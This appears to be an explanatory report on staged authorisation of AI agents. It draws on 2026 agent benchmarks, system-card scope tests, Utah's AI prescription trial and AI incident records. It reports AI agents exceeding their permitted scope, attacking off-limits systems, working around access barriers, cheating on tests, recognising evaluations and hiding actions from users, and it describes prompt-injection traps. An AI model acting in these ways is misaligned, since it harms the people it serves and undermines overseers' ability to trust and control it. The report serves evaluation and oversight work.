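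The researchers scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0. A task it passes in four of five runs scores only 0.36. With enough runs, the erratic claims agent would score about 0.64 and the predictable one 1, although they are equally accurate.

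Consistency was low for all the models. Over two years of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing the same task and don't always use the same one.

Most models still performed well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, although the researchers tested only a few such changes. Many did worse when the same request was worded differently, which is a problem for an insurer because travellers describe a lost suitcase in different ways. On τ-bench, the most common breach of the rules was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

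Running a task five times reveals only fairly large inconsistencies. An agent that fails 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five runs, so detecting rare but serious errors takes far more runs, as it does when judging an agent by its clean record.

The firm also has to check its own test for errors. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set, since some of the apparent failures came from errors in the answer key.

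### The same model in different software

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. A harness, much like scaffolding, is the software around a model. All 20 combinations attempted the same 328 office tasks, for a total of 6,560 runs. Each task contained planted material meant to lead the agent into doing something unsafe, such as leaking data. The researchers judged separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything unsafe.

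The agents finished the task in 93.7% of runs and did something unsafe in 68%. In 66% of runs they did both, so a firm that checked only the finished work would have accepted nearly all of the unsafe runs. Every task contained a trap, so the 68% doesn't estimate how often agents would act unsafely in ordinary office work.

Among runs in which the agent clearly encountered the trap, the unsafe share ranged from 58% to 94% across combinations of model and harness. No harness was the safest for every model. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest unsafe share in all four harnesses, but that share varied from 58% to 64%. Each combination attempted each task only once, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

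How the planted material reached the agent could make a much bigger difference. One type of manipulation led to unsafe behaviour 99% of the time when it came through an add-on skill, but 47% of the time through an outside tool. If the insurance firm tests whether hidden instructions in a PDF can fool its agent, it will still know little about whether the same instructions on a hotel's website would.

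These results support authorising each deployment rather than the model. If a vendor keeps the model but moves it to a new harness, the firm needs to repeat its safety tests.

### Knowing when to stop

In the limited-payment stage, the agent partly decides which claims an adjuster sees, so it must recognise when it lacks information it needs. Ordinary tests rarely measure this because they supply all of that information.

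*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents recognise when they should not go ahead. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and random guessing gets at most 25%.

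The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, but in only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.7% on the first kind and 43.6% on the second, so a test that contained only answerable requests would not show its weakness.

The models did worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, getting 28% of those pairs right. That is discouraging for claims work, since much of an adjuster's job is noticing conflicts, such as a receipt and a police report that give different dates. Better reading might not fix the problem, because where the warning sign emerged only during the task, agents that wrongly carried on had already seen it in 74% of cases. The agents were also no more careful about tasks that changed something, such as sending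 an email, than about tasks that only asked for a report.

Software wrote the tasks, but three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of them to be well designed. Each model attempted each task once, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would stop on one attempt and continue on the next. Newer models may do better.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the company Scale AI (2026), tested the same models on database and software engineering work. The team took 150 tasks of each kind that leading models could usually solve. In each task, they removed three to five necessary facts or made them unclear. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick" pit stops in a race without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, but it usually had to start work before it could discover what was missing.

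The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database: facts supplied | Database: agent must ask | Software: facts supplied | Software: agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

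Part of the drop occurs because the agent has to find every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in a typical task on only 14% of attempts.

The difference between the two kinds of work matters more for staging. In the software tasks, Opus found only 35% of the gaps, and 26% of its questions were relevant, compared with 54% in the other work. An agent that asks sensible questions about refunds may therefore ask poor ones, or none, about medical claims.

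Changing the model can also alter this behaviour. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated how confident various models had to be before they made a decision themselves instead of referring it to someone else. This threshold differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of the same Qwen model, and by 38 between two small GPT-5 models. Neither size nor design predicted it. The tests involved simple two-way predictions, but a firm that upgrades its model should still check whether the number of claims sent to adjusters has changed.

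Agents can get better at this. When Trinh's team trained a smaller model to ask good questions in one kind of work, the model also improved in the other. *Act or Escalate?* got nearly ideal decisions by letting models reason at length and telling them how bad it would be to act wrongly or to ask. If an agent fails a test of this kind, that is therefore a good reason to change its training or instructions and test it again on new cases.

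### Staying within scope

An agent's scope is what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded their scope in several tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying or evading after a software reviewer blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
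| Attacking an off-limits system when the assigned task was extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unauthorised transactions in simulated office work | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask for approval | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Astra did better than Sol in every test. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. The third test is informative because Sol failed it so often. If neither model had failed it, the test might have been too easy.

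The table also shows that an agent that respects one boundary may not respect another. Astra never tried to get past the software reviewer, but it worked around nearly a fifth of the warnings and barriers it met. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero in these tests doesn't prove that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. The tasks were deliberately difficult and ran without some of the usual safeguards, so the insurance firm shouldn't expect 4.3% of its payments to be unauthorised.

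In its own test, the UK's AI Security Institute found failures that OpenAI's zero scores might have obscured. It put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model took malicious action against targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 runs.

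One clearer instruction therefore removed nearly all the failures, which is a strong reason for the firm to write down what its agent may not do. The payment service still has to enforce the €200 limit, though, because forgetting the limits wasn't the main problem. In a set of runs chosen because Astra was likely to exceed its scope, its written reasoning always addressed scope, but it often exceeded it anyway.

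### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be checked, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 of them from tests, to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a real need. On the measure used for the sepsis model, where guessing would score 50%, the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

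Asking a model whether something is a test measures its ability to recognise tests. It doesn't reveal whether the model had noticed while doing the task, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% of cases during one experimental training run.

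When Apollo later tested Astra, it found such statements in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting. These numbers don't form a single trend with the 2025 figures, which came from a different model and set of tests. Apollo had only three days for the work and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because a model mentioned being tested so often.

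Reading a model's written reasoning can also miss awareness that the model never puts into words. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs, so this method may be getting weaker just as awareness becomes more common.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that spoken awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they believed they were being observed. The evidence is mixed, and an average across many models can't show whether the particular agent a firm wants to use behaves differently when it recognises a test.

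More realistic tests may help. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" takes real past conversations and has a new model write the next response. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 classified older tests as tests 99.72% of the time. It classified the simulation as a test 5.12% of the time, about as often as it did real use (about 5.38%).

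To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. Monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though other models had produced that traffic. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test, but it can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in its reasoning.

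An insurer could replay last month's claims in the same way, but these would include only the kinds of claims it already receives. To test the agent on a new kind of insurance, the firm has to invent cases, which are less realistic and so easier for the agent to recognise as tests.

### When the agent cheats

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated by meeting the test's scoring criteria in a way its designers didn't intend.

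The two ends of that range came from the same model but would support very different decisions. The firm would have the same problem if its agent found the file of correct answers and used it to decide the test claims. The agent's perfect score would not show whether it can read a hospital bill.

Testers should decide beforehand how to treat runs in which the agent succeeds by a forbidden route. Such a success may count as a sign of ability when the test is meant to find out how dangerous a model could be. But when the test is meant to decide whether to give an agent authority over payments, cheating is worse than an ordinary mistake, because the agent has failed the test of its claims work and also gone outside its scope.

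### A test that stopped a release

OpenAI already requires an Astra model to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use it as a coding agent. The model then goes through a period of restricted use before wider access. OpenAI introduced these steps after agents being tested broke into a real company's systems.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The decision set OpenAI back against several rivals, which makes it good evidence that a test can help stop a public release. It is weaker evidence that such tests work dependably, because OpenAI both designed them and decided how to act on the results. Another company, or OpenAI under more pressure, might have lowered the pass mark.

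GPT-6 Astra had behaved well in some of OpenAI's published scope tests, scoring zero, and a manager could easily have assumed from the version number that 6.1 was a minor update that would behave the same way. Unless the new tests were much harder, good behaviour in one version did not carry over reliably to the next.

### What a pass and a fail justify

One serious failure is enough reason to withhold authority for the action concerned. If the claims agent refuses a valid hospital bill in a realistic test, the firm knows the agent can make that mistake, though not how often it would do so with real customers. Before relying on this result, the firm should confirm that its answer key was right and that it tested the same model, harness and tools it plans to use. A failure on medical claims doesn't justify removing the agent's authority over baggage claims unless the same fault could affect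 both.

The firm shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the agent thought the test was a simulation. An agent that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real may misbehave if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. Models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their scope. The UK institute couldn't tell how far Astra's attacks were influenced by a belief that the test was simulated. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only targets it had correctly recognised as simulated.

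A pass justifies much less, because it covers only the version of the agent and the kinds of cases tested. It is more convincing if earlier agents failed the test and if someone other than the vendor wrote some of the cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into full use, but warn against treating good scores as sufficient.

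Suppose the claims agent decides 200 invented medical claims correctly in eight runs each, and refers every contradictory one to an adjuster. The firm would then have good reason to let it draft decisions on real medical claims, with adjusters still making the final decisions. Letting the agent pay or refuse those claims alone would not yet be justified, because the test involved no real travellers, doctors or fraudsters.

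## What supervised trials of working agents show

Once an agent has passed its tests, most staged schemes put it to work on real cases while people check what it does. The insurance firm does this in its drafting and approval stages. Real customers bring problems that the test writers didn't think of, and a reviewer can stop a mistake before it hurts anyone. But the results depend on the reviewer as well as the agent, and it is often hard to tell which of them is responsible for a good result.

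### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive particular rules for a limited time so that companies can try out AI under supervision. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025. The waiver lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to another 12.

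A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against an outside database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If it finds nothing wrong, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

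The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, but afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that in the first phase doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. That is stricter than the signed agreement, which sets the number at 250 patients in total. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, also reads the agreement as 250 patients in total in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

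The difference matters because the drugs vary so much. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191, ranging from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner. The agreement sorts them into at least nine classes, so the stricter rule would have required at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. With 250 patients renewing one drug each, the average drug gets between one and two reviewed prescriptions.

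If ten of those patients take a blood thinner, a system that gets one blood thinner renewal in four wrong would still have about a 6% chance of handling all ten correctly. The agreement therefore lets a system qualify to handle a few dangerous cases based on its results in 250 mostly low-risk ones.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in phase 1 but sets no pass marks. The measures are how many requests the system approves, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Only the rate of agreement with doctors helps much in judging safety, and the system could improve its approval figures by being less careful.

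### The first results

The state published five months of results in May 2026. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports work out roughly like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor found the renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
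| System referred the patient, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| System referred the patient, and the doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The second figure is biased upwards because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had queried, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and queried 9% of them, they would have found another 59 doubtful cases.

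Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the published results don't give the number of cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical licensing board, reports that the state has since begun an independent evaluation. It also reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. That suggests the system is about as predictable as another doctor, but doctors can also agree because they all overlooked the same thing.

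The doctors reviewing an AI's work could easily overlook whatever it missed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asks about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor may see a history with no sign of trouble and approve the blood thinner. An adjuster who reads only the agent's summary of a hospital letter likewise can't see what the summary leaves out.

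About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. These results are reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but a doctor authorised every prescription, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without one. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

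The trial was still in phase 1 after seven months, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation. Without the number of cases, we can't tell whether the trial has moved slowly because few patients have used the system or because the state has held it back.

Accounts of phase 2 also differ. Fierce Healthcare says the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to check all of them. The state can amend the plan in writing, so both could have been accurate at the time. Checking only 10% would be a significant loss, because phase 2 is the only phase in which the system acts first and doctors still check every case.

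Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it was overcautious about. That could spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary referral. But the 91% figure comes from the cautious version, and tuning would add borderline cases. Doctors should review those approvals before they are issued, even if the trial has moved to a later stage by then.

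### What the doctors objected to

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a new clinical decision. The state refused the next day, mainly on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good answer for patients in phase 1, but the board's objection is stronger for the later phases.

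This reflects a disagreement about what doctors do now. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than current practice, even if it sometimes misses something. The board describes what a renewal should involve. Both could be right. Finding out would mean sending some patients through the ordinary renewal process and comparing the results, which the agreement doesn't require.

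One critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. He says blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state has removed at least one drug from the list, a treatment for irregular heartbeats. The state's AI office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record for the trial. Its slides for the board list better record requirements among the changes to the trial. Access to the record may improve safety more than a higher agreement rate would, because a reviewer could use it to notice what the patient forgot to mention.

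The American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement between the system and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the system is safe to use without supervision. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems and whether it treats some groups of patients worse. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. If reviewers have this bias, a high agreement rate partly reflects it.

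### Tighter gates in the newer trials

Utah approved three more medical trials in October 2026, and at least one has much clearer conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments from photographs of the patient's face. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), it covers only eight creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. They review those for the next 400 patients weekly, after they are issued, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The licensing board chose a doctor to oversee the reviews.

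Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two doctors check each prescription in the first phase. To advance, the app must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason the patient shouldn't have the drug at all.

This is a better design than Doctronic's because the domain is narrow, mistakes usually just irritate the skin, and a company can fail the trial. Whether a company reaches 95% still depends on how the state counts disagreement. Doctronic's 91%, based on the first doctor's verdict, would fall short, but its 97% would pass.

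The fewer patients who have a hard stop, the easier it is for a flawed app to pass the rule on hard stops. If five of the first 100 patients have one, an app that misses one hard stop in five has a 33% chance of catching them all (0.8⁵). Nolla could get better evidence by adding invented patients who should all be turned away.

### What a low correction rate can mean

Suppose adjusters correct ten of the claims agent's 1,000 drafts. Two very different situations would produce that number.

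| | Wrong drafts | Share that adjusters catch | Corrections | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful adjusters | 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Poor agent, careless adjusters | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

Ten corrections could have more than one explanation, and the head of claims can't tell which is right from the count alone. A falling correction rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the adjusters may have stopped reading its work. The promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice* has this weakness.

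Psychologists were studying this kind of inattention, often called automation complacency, long before AI agents existed. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers do several tasks at once in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to notice when the system missed a fault. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed the same. A consistent agent may likewise make the people checking it less attentive.

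People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An adjuster whose agent makes one mistake in 100 drafts is looking for something equally rare. As the agent improves, she will probably miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes, although the total number of mistakes may still fall.

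Expertise only partly protects reviewers from an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. No patient depended on these ratings, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. But Utah's doctors do a similar job when they read a recommendation before making their own decision.

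### Planting errors

The firm can measure its adjusters' attention by giving them drafts it knows are wrong. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tracks how many the screeners spot.

Suppose the firm slips 40 wrong drafts in among 1,000 real ones, and the adjusters catch 30 of the 40. Their estimated detection rate is 75%. If they also corrected 30 of the real drafts, the agent probably made about 40 mistakes (30 ÷ 0.75), and the adjusters missed about ten. The agent's error rate is then about 4%, rather than the 3% in the correction log.

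With a sample of 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which would put the number of missed mistakes between five and 20. The firm could narrow this range by planting more errors, but each one takes up an adjuster's time.

The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious error, such as a €9,000 refund for a toothbrush, would test only whether the adjuster reads the drafts at all. The agent's real mistakes are more likely to be plausible, such as applying an exclusion that has since changed, and an adjuster may miss them for the same reason the agent made them. The best source of planted errors is therefore the agent's own past mistakes, with the names and dates changed. The planted errors should include wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, and software has to block every planted draft from taking effect, in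 case the adjuster approves it.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because it makes mistakes less rare. This helps customers during the trial, but the firm has to keep planting them after promotion. If it stops, reviewers may pay less attention, and the detection rate measured in the trial will no longer apply.

Doctronic's agreement has doctors review its cases but doesn't test how well they do it. The cases could include invented patients whose answers reveal a new ulcer or a dangerous combination of drugs. If the doctors caught nearly all of these problems, the 91% agreement rate would mean much more.

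### How users supervise coding agents

Most supervision of agents happens in ordinary work rather than in formal trials. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can approve each action or let the agent take every action without asking. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed around 750 sessions.

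Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and stepping in at the right moment could be better supervision than approving every step.

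Experienced users may interrupt more often without watching more closely, because a beginner can reject a bad action when the agent asks for approval, whereas someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt to stop it. The study also can't show how many mistakes either group missed. Anthropic produced the data from its own product. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those for whom the agent works well, so a typical beginner might never come to supervise it in the same way.

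People readily give up approving each action, which is useful for the insurance firm to know. A stage that officially requires approval may be looser in practice by its third month. Mistakes are also easier to reverse in coding than in insurance, since a programmer can often run the code and undo a change, while an adjuster can't call back a payment.

He et al. (July 2026) followed 802 developers as code output doubled. When output doubles, a team has half as much time to review each change, unless it adds reviewers or they give up other work. The doubling doesn't prove that reviews got worse, since agent-written code may be easier to check, but the firm should still set its agent's workload by how many claims its adjusters can read properly.

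### A developer as its own first customer

AI developers often let their own staff use a model before customers do, which makes the company a supervised trial site. By July 2026, OpenAI had paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods without help, after the model acted against instructions. The company later brought it back with monitoring and limited access.

Pausing and then restarting at a smaller scale is what a staged scheme should do. Staff are good early users because they know the model is experimental and the company can withdraw it from all of them at once. Long tasks are hard to supervise by approving single actions, since each step may look reasonable to someone who hasn't followed the previous hundred. It therefore makes sense to monitor the whole run.

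Success inside OpenAI would still be limited evidence for an insurer. OpenAI's staff mostly have technical work for the agent, understand its weaknesses and have little reason to trick it. OpenAI alone also decides when the model is ready to return. Utah's arrangement is stronger on this point because the state can cancel the trial even if Doctronic wants to continue.

### After the review ends

A supervised trial shows how an agent behaves while somebody is checking its work. An agent that can tell when it is being evaluated might treat review as a test and act differently without it. People are more certain to adapt. For example, a patient whose request went to a doctor because she mentioned headaches may leave them out next time to get her pills sooner. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", so many patients will have the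 chance to learn which answers avoid a referral to a doctor.

Utah's second phase, as the agreement describes it, deals with part of this problem. Patients get the drug on the system's decision alone, but a doctor still reads every case afterwards and could notice changes in what patients report. This means a mistake can reach the patient before the doctor sees it. A review a week later is soon enough for an acne cream but may be too late for a blood thinner, so drugs like blood thinners should stay in the first phase for longer. The insurance firm could run a similar phase for small baggage claims.

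Rare cases are a problem in every phase. Suppose that in phase 3 the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one dangerous mistake a month. If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, they would see a dangerous mistake once every 20 months on average. If they notice 75% of the mistakes they see, they would catch one every 27 months or nearly so, which is longer than the trial can last even with its extension.

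Doctors could find such mistakes sooner by choosing which renewals to review. If 30 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners, reviewing all 30 and a random 20 of the rest takes no more work than the 5% sample. The random 20 are still necessary because the next dangerous mistake may involve a drug that nobody considered risky.

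## What incident records show and miss

In the last phase of Utah's prescription trial, doctors check only a small sample of renewals, so they could take more than two years to catch a rare but dangerous mistake. An incident record can reveal such mistakes sooner because it gathers failures from many users and companies. The insurance firm could record its own claims agent's failures and look up those of other agents built on the same model. How much these records help the head of claims at a gate depends on which failures they include and how soon those failures are added.

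### What a record needs

The firm has to define an incident before it can count any. If it counts only payments that lost money, it leaves out travellers' valid claims that the agent refused, and the €9,000 payment that the agent tried to make but the payment service blocked. The blocked payment did no harm, but the head of claims would want to know about it before she raised the limit.

Someone also needs a duty to report failures, because an adjuster who approved a bad draft has a reason to keep quiet, and so does a vendor whose model is up for renewal. Even with that duty, failures that nobody notices will go unreported and make the agent look safer than it is.

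An incident count means little without the number of cases the agent has handled. Suppose one vendor reports ten harmful failures in a million claims and another reports two in 50,000. The first vendor's agent has one reported failure per 100,000 claims, and the second's has one per 25,000. If both vendors look equally hard for failures, the first has the better agent despite reporting more of them.

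An incident record needs enough detail for an investigator to find the cause. An entry such as "Agent wrongly refused a medical claim" is enough to count the incident, but it doesn't show whether the agent misread a letter, used an outdated policy or obeyed a hidden instruction in a PDF. To tell these apart, the investigator needs to know which version of the agent was running, what it read and which tools it used.

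### Aviation, driving and AI

Aviation comes closest to meeting all these needs. The federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles meets some of them, and the public databases of AI incidents meet very few.

| | American aviation | Federal crash order | Public AI databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Accidents and listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight | Crashes above set levels of harm, if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash | Varies, and can include events that harmed nobody |
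| Who must report | The aircraft's operator, immediately | Named manufacturers and operators, within five days for serious crashes | Nobody |
| How events come to light | Crews, damage and flight recorders | Vehicle data, police and other road users | Mostly news reports and company announcements |
| Exposure | Airlines report flight hours and departures | The order doesn't ask for miles driven | Usually unknown |
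| Finding the cause | Investigators examine the aircraft and its recorders | The company gives an account and the regulator can ask for more | Whatever the company or the press has published |

Aviation also has a channel for reporting near misses. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A pilot may therefore admit that she misheard an altitude, which no instrument would have recorded. People choose what to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often such errors happen. The firm could offer similar protection to adjusters who admit approving a draft without reading it.

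The version of the crash order that took effect in June 2025 clearly defines what companies must report and obliges them to report it, but it covers only crashes. The freeway incidents behind Waymo's latest ban involved no collisions, so the order alone wouldn't have revealed them. The order also depends on companies to report fully, and Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 for omitting from its reports that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

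Public AI databases use looser definitions. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), covers the reported closure of a team. An AI system classified the closure as a "hazard" because weaker oversight could lead to harm later. Such entries may interest a policymaker, but a count that combines team closures with agents' mistakes can't help the head of claims.

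METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more useful because it includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It scores each of the 44 cases for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and how much it tried to hide. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user looked more closely.

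No agent in the catalogue succeeded in disabling its monitors or erasing the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that did so would be much less likely to appear in it.

### How long incidents stay hidden

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

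Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show long delays in reporting the incident. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It told Services Australia, the responsible agency, 29 days later, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The public learned of the incident on about 24 September.

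Other AI incidents took even longer to emerge. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an OpenAI model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
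|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 10 September (the agency) | 83 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July (the public) | At least 91 days for the earliest |
| Gemini model enters three companies | May 2026 | September (confirmation) | At least 93 days |
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 (the public) | At least 320 days |

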